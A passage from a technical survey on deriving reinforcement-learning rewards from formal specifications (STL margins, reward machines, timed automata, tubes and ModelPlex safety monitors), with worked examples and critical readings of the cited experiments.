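With each STL inequality written as $\mu(x) \ge 0$, the margin $\rho$ of a formula at time $t$ comes from the margins of its parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu \ge 0,\, t) &= \mu(x_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
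\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2,\, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')
\end{aligned}
$$

"And" and "always" take the minimum of the margins of their parts, because every part has to hold. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum, because one part is enough. Bozkurt and colleagues print a maximum in the rule for "and", which must be a misprint, since it would give a positive margin to a trace that met one half of a conjunction and broke the other.

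Suppose the delivery car must always drive below 22 metres per second and eventually come within 5 metres of the depot. A short trace has three steps:

| Step | Speed | 22 − speed | Distance | 5 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 | 40 | −35 |
| 2 | 21 | 1 | 15 | −10 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The speed part of the formula has a margin of 1, the smallest number in its column, and the distance part has a margin of 2, the largest in its column. The margin of the whole formula is the smaller of these two, which is 1.

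### Only the worst term moves the score

If the car ends 7 metres from the depot instead of 3, the distance term drops to −2 and so does the whole score. The car's speed then stops mattering over a wide range. The score is −2 whether the car peaks at 10 metres per second or breaks the limit at 24. The score can even reward speeding. A run that peaks at 23 metres per second and ends 6 metres away scores −1, which is higher than the score of a run that stays within the speed limit but ends 7 metres away. This effect is called masking, because the worst term hides all the others.

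Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, count it as a strength that the score depends only on the smallest margin, because the learner then doesn't waste effort on subtasks that already go well. They add that this makes the reward sensitive to scale. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the speed margin of 1 in the table becomes 3.6. The distance margin of 2 is then the smaller one, so the score rises from 1 to 2 although the car has driven the same way. Li and colleagues rescaled the terms by hand to avoid this. Choosing the scales is a milder version of choosing the weights in an ordinary reward function, since it changes what the learner works on but not whether a trace passes.

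### The first robots trained on margins

Li and colleagues also dropped STL's compulsory time limits. In their example, a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge rarely knows how many seconds each movement should take, and a badly chosen limit can make the task impossible. Their truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) applies to finite traces of any length and still measures the margin by which a constraint is met. The agent receives its reward once, at the end of the run. Their algorithm samples a batch of runs, gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its margin, and moves the policy towards the weighted average.

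Li and colleagues first tested the margin reward on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a carefully tuned distance reward did about as well as the margin reward. The margin reward did much better when the arm had to visit three goals in order. They judged all the policies by their margins, which favours the policy trained on margins, though the hand-written rewards offer no obvious common scale for comparing policies.

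The test on a physical robot is harder to dispute. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, and release the bread only once it reached the slot. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, with each attempt lasting about six seconds. The policy trained on the margin succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper. Li and colleagues had tuned that reward's three coefficients by hand because an exhaustive search on a real robot would have taken too long.

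Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, objected that a margin for the whole run gives every state the same credit, including states where the agent acted badly. They instead computed margins over short stretches of the run and gave each state the margin of the stretch that followed it. On the standard cart-pole task, where a cart must keep a pole upright, the usual reward lets the cart drift slowly sideways until the episode ends. Their formula also requires the cart to come almost to rest repeatedly. Their agent learned to keep the pole up sooner than one trained on the usual reward.

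Their drone experiment shows a drawback of short stretches. The formula required the drone to come within five centimetres of its goal in at most five seconds, but the stretch lasted only half a second (100 steps of five milliseconds). The reward could therefore measure how close the drone came in the next half-second, but not whether it would meet the five-second deadline.

### Why the agent needs a memory

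As with the weighbridge rule, the right action depends on where the car has already been, and with a deadline it also depends on how much time is left. For the simple formula above, it would be enough to remember the time, the highest speed so far and the smallest distance so far. Nested operators need more memory. For example, "At every moment, reach A within the next three minutes" opens a new three-minute window at every step, and each window has its own closest approach to A. An automaton for linear temporal logic (LTL) can summarise the past in a handful of states because it only tracks true-or-false labels and has no clock.

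Aksaray and colleagues addressed this by defining the agent's state as the last $\tau$ states it visited, where $\tau$ is the number of steps the inner formula spans. On their 16-cell grid with $\tau = 3$, this gave 676 possible histories. The number can grow as $m^{\tau}$ for an environment with $m$ states, which rules out tables for long deadlines. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the same construction but need an even longer history, because their margin measures how much earlier or later a signal can shift before the verdict changes.

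*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the history with one counter, called a flag, for each inner part of the formula. For "visit A within ten steps", the flag is set to 1 when the agent visits A and falls by a ninth at each later step. For "stay in A for ten steps", the flag rises while the agent stays in A and drops to 0 when the agent leaves. On a grid of 36 cells, with two flags of ten values each, the table covers 3,600 states. Ten-step histories on the same grid could number more than $10^{15}$.

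The saving has two drawbacks. The formula can have only two layers of temporal operators, which excludes a task such as "always, if the alarm sounds, eventually reach the exit and then stay there". The flags also record only whether each part holds, so the reward shows whether each window passes but not by what margin. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) uses similar flags to keep the formula as a constraint alongside a separate cost.

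### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

A memory solves only half of the problem, because Q-learning maximises a sum and the margin is a minimum or maximum over time. Aksaray and colleagues bridged the gap with an approximation:

$$\max(x_1, \dots, x_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i}.$$

The approximation error is at most $(\log n)/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ makes it small. The method then drops the logarithm and gives the agent a reward at each step of $e^{\beta\rho}$ for an "eventually" formula or $-e^{-\beta\rho}$ for an "always" formula, where $\rho$ is the margin of the inner formula on the recent history. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) applies the same approximation to the verdict on each window and trains neural networks with it.

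Aksaray and colleagues also state a theorem that the resulting policy is nearly as good as the best one. The proof assumes that the policy with the highest average of a sum of exponentials also has the highest average of that sum's logarithm. This holds if every run of a policy turns out the same, but it can fail if chance affects the outcome. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and the task is decided in a single step. A policy that always achieves a margin of 0.5 earns $e^{5}$, or about 148. A policy that achieves a margin of 1 in one run out of ten and −1 in the rest earns about 2,203 on average. The learner would choose the second policy, even though it breaks the formula in nine runs out of ten.

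Smoothing can also reduce masking, because every term has some influence on the score. With $\beta = 1$, margins of 1 and 2 joined by "and" have a smoothed minimum of 0.69, and raising the 2 to a 3 lifts it to 0.87. But a trace that satisfies the constraint can now get a negative score, as when two margins of 0.5 give −0.19. Raising $\beta$ corrects the sign but brings back the masking.

### Giving each subgoal a time

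*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) compared several of these remedies and found that rewarding the margin alone fails on long tasks. They argue that the main obstacle is the word "eventually", which leaves the time open. If a robot must reach A and B at some point in the next 160 steps, it has no definite next goal. Their method picks a time for each, say step 35 for A and step 120 for B, and trains the policy to follow whatever schedule it is given. A second network guides the search for good schedules by estimating how well each will turn out.

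They tested the method on five simulated machines, with ten formulas for each. On a point moving in a plane, it succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases, close to the 84.1 per cent for Aksaray and colleagues' stacked histories. The gap was wider on harder machines, with the method reaching 86.5 per cent on a drone and 61.6 per cent on a four-legged robot, where most of the alternatives stayed below 10. The alternatives also had an advantage, since they got ten attempts at each task and kept the one with the best margin. In a separate test on the moving point, stacked histories, flags and networks with built-in memory all did much worse as the task grew from 100 steps to 1,000.

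Meng and colleagues also removed parts of their reward to see which mattered. The success rate was 11.7 per cent when the agent had the same extra state information but only the margin as reward. A penalty for entering forbidden regions raised it to 46.9 per cent, and a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal raised it to 84.6. The full method reached 89.0. This is the clearest evidence that a margin reward given at the end is too little feedback for a long task, even when the agent's state includes the information it needs. Li and colleagues' robot succeeded with such a reward, but its task took six seconds and its policy was largely a schedule of movements.

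The extra terms bring back the hand-tuning that formulas were meant to avoid. The full reward has four hand-set weights, and the penalty for entering a forbidden region is 3 for the drone, 3.5 for a wheeled robot and 1.5 for the four-legged one. The method also excludes formulas with "or" and formulas that require something to happen again and again.

### Reward machines with STL events

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state when certain events occur and gives a reward for each transition. Like the automata used for LTL, it serves as the agent's memory, but the designer can specify it directly and choose the rewards.

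In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use STL formulas to trigger the reward machine's moves. An event occurs when a formula's margin passes a chosen threshold. They recommend formulas that span about ten steps, because the margin of a formula about the whole episode is not very informative halfway through. Since the agent acts before the trace is complete, their program uses upper and lower bounds on the margin.

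Their cart-pole task shows how the formulas can improve training. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the visit to A, and 10 for each step in B. Some policies kept the cart on the left for a reward of 2 per step and never moved it to B. The researchers wrote a formula that holds if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. They ended the episode whenever the formula held. All ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000 with this rule, whereas some got stuck at about 800 without it.

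They also trained an agent to fetch a key and open a door on grids of increasing size. On the largest, 12 by 12 cells, the agent with the reward machine averaged 0.98 over five training runs, and an ordinary agent averaged 0.20, which is what one success in five would give. The machine helped by recording that the agent had the key and marking the halfway point. This gain has little to do with margins, since the agent either has the key or doesn't.

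### Building the machine from the formula

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues design their machines and set the rewards by hand, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues derive both from the STL formula, whose operators can be nested to any depth. They translate the formula into a timed automaton, which has a clock as well as states (called "locations"). Where the formula allows alternatives, the agent chooses one as an extra action. Where it sets two requirements at once, the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed, and a copy with a deadline starts its own clock at zero.

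To track the copies, the program spreads a total probability of 1 over the locations and stores it in a list, with one entry for each running clock. At each step it gives the agent a reward equal to a fixed amount times the probability in accepting locations. The reward depends on the margin because the program treats each measurement in the inequalities as slightly noisy. An inequality counts as certainly true when the measured value is far inside the limit, and as true with probability 0.5 when the value is exactly on the limit.

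In their worked example, a cart must eventually reach the stretch between positions 3 and 5, and from then on return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The full payment is 0.1:

| Position | Accepting | Waiting on a clock | Failed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the agent commits to staying in the stretch from now on. Position 3.1 is only just inside, so it counts as inside with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 counts as a departure and splits in half. One half is used to track later departures, and the other to track whether the cart returns, with a new clock. Position 5.0 is on the edge, so half of the 0.2 pending a return counts as returned, and another 0.2 becomes pending on a second clock. By the last row, the first clock has passed one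 time unit and its remaining 0.1 has failed permanently, but the second clock is still within the limit and its 0.2 counts as returned.

With the split, the reward is a weighted average over the formula's duties, so each duty affects the score and none masks the others. However, an agent that neglects one duty can still earn most of the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest possible return, 1, meets the formula with probability 1. The converse doesn't hold, because a cart that leaves the stretch and returns in time obeys the formula but loses some reward while the clock is running.

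### Five simulated tasks

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart-pole, three simulated robot arms and a simulated robot hand. In each, the formula concerned only one horizontal position, $x$. The "partial" task was to move $x$ above 3 and later below −3 while always keeping it between −6 and 6. The "full" task also required the machine to return to the middle, between −2 and 2, within 30 steps after each visit to either side. The researchers switched off the simulators' own rewards, so the agents learned from the formula alone. They trained each method's agents for 400,000 steps with five random seeds, and every 5,000 steps they tested them on 100 episodes of up to 500 steps.

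At every step, the alternatives received the margin of the trace up to that point as a reward. Some also received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and one used an LSTM, a neural network that learns which past information to keep. Another version of the new method counted each inequality as either true or false.

Both versions of the new method quickly reached a 100 per cent satisfaction rate on the partial task. They beat the alternatives on every machine except the Fetch arm, where the alternatives were competitive. On the full task, both versions reached or came close to 100 per cent, while the alternatives did much worse than they had on the partial task. The alternatives had no clock, and even a record of the whole episode didn't make up for that.

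The two versions had nearly the same satisfaction rates, but the one with noisy inequalities generally achieved higher margins than the true-or-false version and the alternatives. The best possible margin was 1.5, for a cart that turns round at 4.5, halfway between the target's edge and the forbidden zone. In these tasks, the automaton seems to produce the compliance, while the noisy inequalities seem to keep the agent further from the limits. The published averages count every negative margin as zero, so they don't show by how much the failing policies violated the constraints.

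The alternatives differed in both memory and reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each. Testing an agent with the automaton's memory and the ordinary margin as its reward would have helped separate the two. Bozkurt and colleagues also left out the methods limited to simpler formulas, so the results don't show whether flags would have done as well on the partial task.

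The method's main limitation is its list of clocks, which can in principle grow without end because each step at which a deadline starts can add an entry. The experiments capped the list at 50 entries. When the list is full, the program discards any new entry and counts its probability as failure, so an agent with many deadlines running at once loses reward even if it meets them all. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest storing ranges of clock values to save space.

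### Staying inside a tube

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, need neither a history nor a list of clocks. Before training, they compute a tube, which is a region of the state space that moves and changes size over time. Any trace that stays inside it from start to finish is certain to meet the formula with a positive margin. If the tube is a ball with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward is

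$$R(x, t) = k\,\big(r(t) - \lVert x - c(t) \rVert\big).$$

The reward is positive inside the tube, negative outside it and highest at the centre. The agent needs to know only its state and the time, and it gets feedback at every step.

They trained three simulated machines this way: a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft. Computing a tube took about a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The cart-pole had the most demanding task. It had to swing its pole up from hanging, keep it within 15 degrees of vertical from the fifth second on, and be in one place from second 10 to 12 and in another from second 18 to 20. It met the formula despite briefly leaving the tube between seconds 10 and 12, because staying in the tube is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the formula. The researchers value the way the policy steered back afterwards, but acknowledge that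 in a safety-critical setting even a short exit could mean a collision. They show example runs but report no success rates, so it's hard to compare the method's reliability with the others'.

Tubes can also be boxes, with an upper and a lower bound for each variable. The reward then adds up the signed distances to the nearest bounds, so a cart that is 2 units inside its bounds on one variable and 1 unit outside on another still earns a positive reward if the gains are equal. The tube also fixes the timing and the choice between alternatives before the agent has learned how the machine moves. Whether a tube is valid depends only on the formula, so the machine may be unable to follow a valid tube.

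## Deriving the feedback from a formally verified model

A car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 46 metres to slow to 40 km/h if it can brake at 3 metres per second squared. Suppose a 40 km/h zone starts 45 metres ahead and the limit is 80 km/h until then. The car is still within the limit, but it can no longer slow down enough before the zone. If the learner were penalised only for speeding, it would receive the penalty when the car entered the zone, more than twenty control steps later if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

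Qian and Mitsch give the agent feedback when it makes the mistake. They start from a model of how the car moves and a proof that the car will slow down in time if it is controlled according to the model. The model determines which accelerations are acceptable at each moment, so a program can score the agent's choice before the car carries it out.

### A speed controller in differential dynamic logic

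Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for machines that move continuously but whose controllers make decisions at separate moments. The designer describes the machine as a short program. The instruction $a := *$ gives $a$ any value at all, $?Q$ abandons the run unless $Q$ is true, $\cup$ offers a choice between two instructions, and a differential equation lets time pass. Qian and Mitsch adapted their program from a model of the European train control system:

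$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{cruise:}\quad & (?\,v \le v_{\text{des}};\ a := *;\ ?\,{-B} \le a \le A)\ \cup\ (?\,v \ge v_{\text{des}};\ a := *;\ ?\,{-B} \le a \le 0)\\
\textit{protect:}\quad & \text{if } e - p \le D \text{ then } a := -B\\
\textit{move:}\quad & t := 0;\ \{p' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1 \ \&\ v \ge 0 \wedge t \le \varepsilon\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The car has position $p$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$. It can accelerate at up to $A$ and brake at up to $B$. A sign at position $e$ sets a new speed limit $d$. Up to the cruising speed $v_{\text{des}}$, the controller may choose any acceleration the car is capable of. Above it, the controller may only brake or hold the speed constant. The "protect" line overrides this choice with full braking once the sign is within a distance $D$. The car then moves for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds, and the program starts again.

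The critical distance is

$$D = \frac{v^2 - d^2}{2B} + \Big(\frac{A}{B} + 1\Big)\Big(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + v\varepsilon\Big).$$

The fraction on the left is the distance the car needs to brake from $v$ to $d$. The rest allows for the controller's delay. In the worst case, the car accelerates as hard as it can for a whole cycle before the controller can react. It covers $v\varepsilon + \frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2$ metres in that time, and the speed it gains adds $A/B$ times that distance to its braking distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $A = B = 3$, a cycle of 0.1 seconds and a limit of 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) ahead, the braking distance is 46.1 metres and the allowance for delay is 4.0 metres, so $D$ is about 50.1 metres.

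In dL, $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of the program $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that it holds after at least one. The safety claim is that the car is at or below the new limit when it reaches the sign, whatever the controller chooses and however often the loop repeats, so it has the form $[\alpha]P$. To prove such a claim, one finds an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through each pass of the loop and implies $P$. A natural invariant here is that the car still has room to brake, $(v^2 - d^2)/2B \le e - p$. The proof then covers every speed and distance that meets this condition, which simulation could not. The controller can still drive in different ways, since the model only rules out choices that could be unsafe.

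### Turning the model into arithmetic

The proof applies only to a car that behaves as the model allows, and a learning agent might do anything. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to generate a monitor that checks each action against a verified model. The version that Qian and Mitsch use compares the state $s_0$, before the agent chooses, with the state $s_1$, after it has chosen an acceleration $a^+$ but before the car has moved. The check asks whether the controller part of the model could have made the same choice:

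$$\langle \textit{cruise};\ \textit{protect} \rangle\,(a = a^+).$$

To answer this directly, a program would have to search through the model's options at every step. ModelPlex has a theorem prover do the work once, before training starts. The prover replaces each instruction with ordinary logic: a test becomes "and", a choice becomes "or", and $a := *$ becomes "there is some $a$". The statement that there is some $a$ between $-B$ and $A$ that equals $a^+$ then shortens to $-B \le a^+ \le A$. For the whole controller, the result is a formula with three alternatives:

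$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{below:}\quad & 0 \le v \le v_{\text{des}} \,\wedge\, -B \le a^+ \le A \,\wedge\, e - p > D\\
\textit{above:}\quad & 0 \le v_{\text{des}} \le v \,\wedge\, -B \le a^+ \le 0 \,\wedge\, e - p > D\\
\textit{braking:}\quad & 0 \le v \,\wedge\, a^+ = -B \,\wedge\, e - p \le D
\end{aligned}
$$

The action complies if any of the three conditions holds. The program evaluates the formula by inserting the current measurements, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. The monitor needs no memory of the run, whereas temporal formulas require automata and histories.

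The derivation also protects against mistakes that are easy to make by hand. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a water tank, where a person might check that the water level is physically possible at the end of a control cycle but forget to check it at the beginning. They also explain that monitoring the safety property itself isn't enough, because an alarm that goes off when the tank overflows comes too late.

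### Grading the check

ModelPlex returns true or false. Qian and Mitsch convert its formula into a score using almost the same minimum and maximum rules as for an STL margin.

Qian and Mitsch changed the rule for equalities. The usual rules score $\theta = 0$ as $-|\theta|$, which is at most 0, so a conjunction containing an equality could never score above 0, even if the car met the other conditions by a wide margin. They therefore leave an equality out of the minimum when it holds. When it fails, $-|\theta|$ becomes the score of the whole conjunction.

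The table gives the scores for a car at 20 m/s in the 80 km/h zone (22.2 m/s), with the 40 km/h sign ahead and $D$ at 50.1 metres:

| Metres to the sign | Acceleration (m/s²) | "Below" | "Above" | "Braking" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2 | −2.2 | −4 | 2 |
| 45 | 1 | −5.1 | −5.1 | −4 | −4 |
| 45 | −3 | −5.1 | −5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 60 | −3 | 0 | −2.2 | −9.9 | 0 |
| 50.1 (exactly $D$) | 1 | 0 | −2.2 | −4 | 0 |

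At 60 metres the car may still accelerate, so accelerating at 1 m/s² gets a positive score. At 45 metres the same acceleration scores −4 and full braking scores 5.1. The learner gets this feedback while the car is still in a legal state.

Qian and Mitsch prove that a positive score implies the action satisfies the formula and a negative score implies a violation. A score of zero implies neither. Full braking at 60 metres is allowed and scores 0, because the car has no braking power in reserve. Accelerating at exactly the critical distance also scores 0, but it violates the formula, which requires the distance to be strictly greater than $D$. If all the comparisons in the formula were strict, or all of them allowed equality, a score of zero would also show whether the action satisfies it.

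The size of the score is harder to interpret than its sign. At 60 metres, the car has 9.9 metres left before it must brake, is 2.2 m/s below the limit and could increase its acceleration by 2 m/s². The score is the smallest of these numbers, 2, even though they have different units. Like an STL margin, it therefore depends on the choice of units. At 45 metres, the −4 is the difference in acceleration between the agent's choice and full braking, while the 5.1 is a distance.

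The 5.1 measures how far the car has gone past the point where it had to start braking, so a later reaction scores higher. A car that first brakes 20 metres from the sign scores 20, the highest in this example, and passes the sign at 60 km/h. It complies with the formula because the model allows only full braking by then. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem for these monitors guarantees safety only if the invariant held before the agent made its choice, and the invariant did not hold in this case.

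The score also jumps at maximum braking. At 45 metres, braking at 2.9 m/s² scores −0.1 and braking at 3 m/s² scores 5.1. An agent that picks its acceleration from a continuous range will rarely choose the maximum exactly, so it will usually get a small negative score even when it brakes almost as hard as it can.

The formula doesn't forbid exceeding the current speed limit either, because the proof behind it is about the next limit. In the experiment, Qian and Mitsch use the current limit as the cruising speed $v_{\text{des}}$, and a car above its cruising speed only has to avoid accelerating. For example, a car doing 100 km/h in the 80 zone, 200 metres before the sign and slowing by 1 m/s², has a score of 1.

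### Putting the score into the reward

A safety score doesn't reward the car for reaching its destination, so Qian and Mitsch combine it with a goal reward $R_G$ in three ways.

Their logical constraint reward uses the score as a penalty on violations only:

$$
R = \begin{cases} R_G & \text{if the action meets the formula,}\\ R_G + R_S & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}
$$

where $R_S$ is the score. They ignore positive scores because these are often highest deep inside the safe region, and an agent rewarded for them might become too cautious to make progress. A slight violation has a score close to zero, however, so the time it saves could be worth more than the penalty. When the goal reward consists only of penalties, they recommend making each violation cost more by subtracting the size of the worst possible goal reward as well.

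The next option is to rescale the score with a function that preserves its sign, so that the lemma still holds. Cubing negative scores, for instance, turns −2 into −8, but it also turns −0.5 into −0.125, which weakens the penalty for small violations. Another function replaces a positive score $r$ with $1/r$ to encourage driving close to the limit. The reward then grows without bound as $r$ approaches zero, just short of a violation.

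Rescaling can also apply to single terms, such as those that compare the car's speed with its cruising speed. Qian and Mitsch use this to treat speeding as more serious than, say, braking harder than the model assumed. In their example, they take the cube root of violations below 1 m/s and cube larger ones, which increases the penalty for both.

For this formula, though, taking the maximum largely cancels the effect of rescaling. If a car is 2 m/s over the current limit, far from the sign, and accelerating at 0.5 m/s², rescaling lowers its speed term from −2 to −8, but its score stays at −0.5 because the "above" alternative only penalises the acceleration. With $A = 3$, a speeding car that still has room to brake can never score below −3, however fast it goes. Designers who rescale one term therefore need to check that it can affect the overall score.

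The last option is potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the score rather than its level. It assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, here the safety score, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such a term never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that no other kind of added transition reward has this guarantee in every Markov decision process. The reason is that the added terms cancel over a run. When the learner discounts by the same $\gamma$,

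$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

as long as the potential stays bounded. Every policy starts in the same state and gets the same extra total. The agent can't collect points by repeatedly entering and leaving danger, but it does get immediate feedback when an action makes things better or worse.

### Does the shaping guarantee apply?

Qian and Mitsch depart from the theorem by setting the factor in the shaping term to 1. They also make the potential depend on an action as well as a state, because the monitor scores the choice of an action.

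The factor of 1 would be correct for a learner that doesn't discount. They took their training settings from Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues (2021), in *LongiControl*, who list a discount of 0.99. The terms then no longer cancel completely, and the total becomes

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t).$$

In effect, the agent gets 1 per cent of its safety score as an additional reward at every step. This probably has little effect, because a steady score of 2 adds 0.02 per step, while driving 10 per cent below the limit reduces the goal reward by 0.1 per step.

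Action-dependent potentials have caused problems before. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that converted arbitrary rewards into such potentials and was thought to preserve the optimal policy, until later researchers showed that the method could change that policy. Safe versions include the "look-back" advice in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), which compares the score of the current action with that of the previous one, and the shaping advice for continuous actions in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Qian and Mitsch's shaping term has the look-back form, except that the previous score should be divided by the discount factor.

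The dependence on the previous action matters less in the experiment because the agent's state includes the previous acceleration, so one can work out the car's previous speed and position. The earlier score is therefore a function of the current state, as the original theorem requires, except at the step where the limit changes.

More fundamentally, shaping can't impose a constraint. If the theorem holds exactly, adding the safety score doesn't change which policy is optimal. Qian and Mitsch say the shaping term replaces the speeding penalty in the standard reward, which leaves penalties for slowness, energy use and jerk. Dohmen and colleagues had already trained an agent on the slowness term alone. That term measures the difference from the speed limit in either direction, so being 5 km/h too fast was penalised no more than being 5 km/h too slow, and the agent broke the limits. A designer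 who wants both the guarantee and the constraint has to keep a penalty for violations in the original reward and use shaping only to speed up learning.

### The LongiControl experiment

LongiControl, the environment that Dohmen and colleagues built, simulates an electric car on a single-lane road. The agent observes its speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit and up to two changes of limit within the next 150 metres. The car's motion follows the same equations as the dL model, so the model describes exactly how position and speed change. The model may not describe the brakes accurately, because it uses 3 m/s² throughout, while the available acceleration and braking in the published environment depend on speed. The safety proof applies to the simulated car only if it can always brake at least that hard.

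The test road has speed limits of 50, 80 and 40 km/h for 250 metres each, then 50 km/h again. The standard reward weights slowness, jerk and speeding at 1 and energy use at 0.5. Qian and Mitsch replaced the speeding penalty, a flat 1 per step, with each of their rewards in turn.

They connected the model to the road in two ways. In the first, the car must have slowed to the next limit by the time it reaches the sign. In the second, it must meet the current limit by the end of the zone. They introduced this unusual rule to test whether changing the model would change the learned behaviour.

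They trained the agents with soft actor-critic, a neural method for continuous actions that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Each agent's return in the table uses the reward it was trained on:

| Reward | Configuration | Epochs to converge | Return at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, hand-tuned | none | 3,000 | about −200 |
| Logical constraint reward | first | 1,250 | −300 |
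| Logical constraint reward | second | 1,750 | −325 |
| Rescaled score | second | 3,000 | −310 |
| Potential-based shaping | second | 2,250 | −300 |

In the first configuration, some agents trained with the logical constraint reward stayed further below the speed limit than the baseline agent. Others still sped when the next limit was lower than the current one. The road's only such drop, from 80 to 40 km/h, is also the only place where the model's braking rule makes a difference. Qian and Mitsch suggest stronger penalties or a shield, but they don't report how many agents failed or by how much.

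In the second configuration, the agents trained with the logical constraint reward and with shaping never violated the monitor. This result is weaker than it sounds because that monitor permits a lot of speeding. A car could enter the 40 zone at 80 km/h and hold that speed for about 180 metres before the formula required it to brake. The agent with the rescaled score changed its behaviour most clearly. It approached 80 km/h towards the end of the 80 zone, as the modified model encouraged, but then violated the monitor as it entered the 40 zone.

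### How much the experiment supports

Qian and Mitsch conclude that their rewards generally keep agents as safe as a hand-tuned reward does, and that some of them converge faster. The safety conclusion is modest and fits the results, except for the agents that sped. A score generated largely from a model did roughly the job of a speeding penalty chosen and weighted by hand. The designer still had to set the offset, the rescaling functions and the weights of the other three penalties.

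The evidence for faster convergence is weaker. Qian and Mitsch trained the new agents with a learning rate of 0.00001 and the baseline with 0.0001, ten times as high, while Dohmen and colleagues had used 0.001. This difference could favour either side, because a lower rate usually slows learning, but a higher one can make an agent fluctuate for longer before it settles. Only a comparison at equal rates could separate the effect of the reward from that of the rate.

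The returns in the table come from different reward functions, so −300 isn't necessarily worse than −200, as Qian and Mitsch point out. When they scored all the finished agents with the standard reward, the baseline agent scored highest, as expected, since it had trained on that reward. This leaves open whether the new agents learned faster or just settled sooner on more cautious driving. Qian and Mitsch interpret the new agents' larger gap to the limit as greater robustness, but the task was to drive as close to the limit as possible, so the gap is also lost performance.

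The caution may partly come from the formula. Once the car is within the critical distance, anything short of full braking counts as a violation, and the offset adds a fixed penalty. An agent can avoid this by slowing down early enough to stay outside that distance. Qian and Mitsch set the offset to 1, intending it to exceed the largest penalty in the goal reward. But with the jerk term as Dohmen and colleagues print it, changing acceleration by 1 m/s² within a single step carries a penalty of 10 points, so a sudden switch to full braking could be penalized more than the violation it prevents. That would give an agent another reason either to brake early or to brake too little.

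### Earlier and later work with the same monitors

Fulton and Platzer (2018) tried using a ModelPlex monitor as a source of reward before the speed-limit experiment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* mainly used such monitors to block unsafe actions, but it also used one to reward the agent in situations that the model didn't cover. The agent controlled a car that had to follow another without hitting it. At random moments the simulator pushed the two cars closer together, which the model didn't allow for. The agent could then choose any action, and one version of it got a reward for returning to states that the model described.

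When the disturbance probability was 5 per cent, the version with this reward crashed from 2 starting states and the version without it from 3. At 25 per cent the figures were 16 and 18, and at 50 per cent, 34 and 41. These differences are small among as many as 20,000 starting states, and Fulton and Platzer call the experiments preliminary. Their reward measured the distance from the whole model, including its physics, and applied only after something had gone wrong. Qian and Mitsch instead score the agent's choice at every step.

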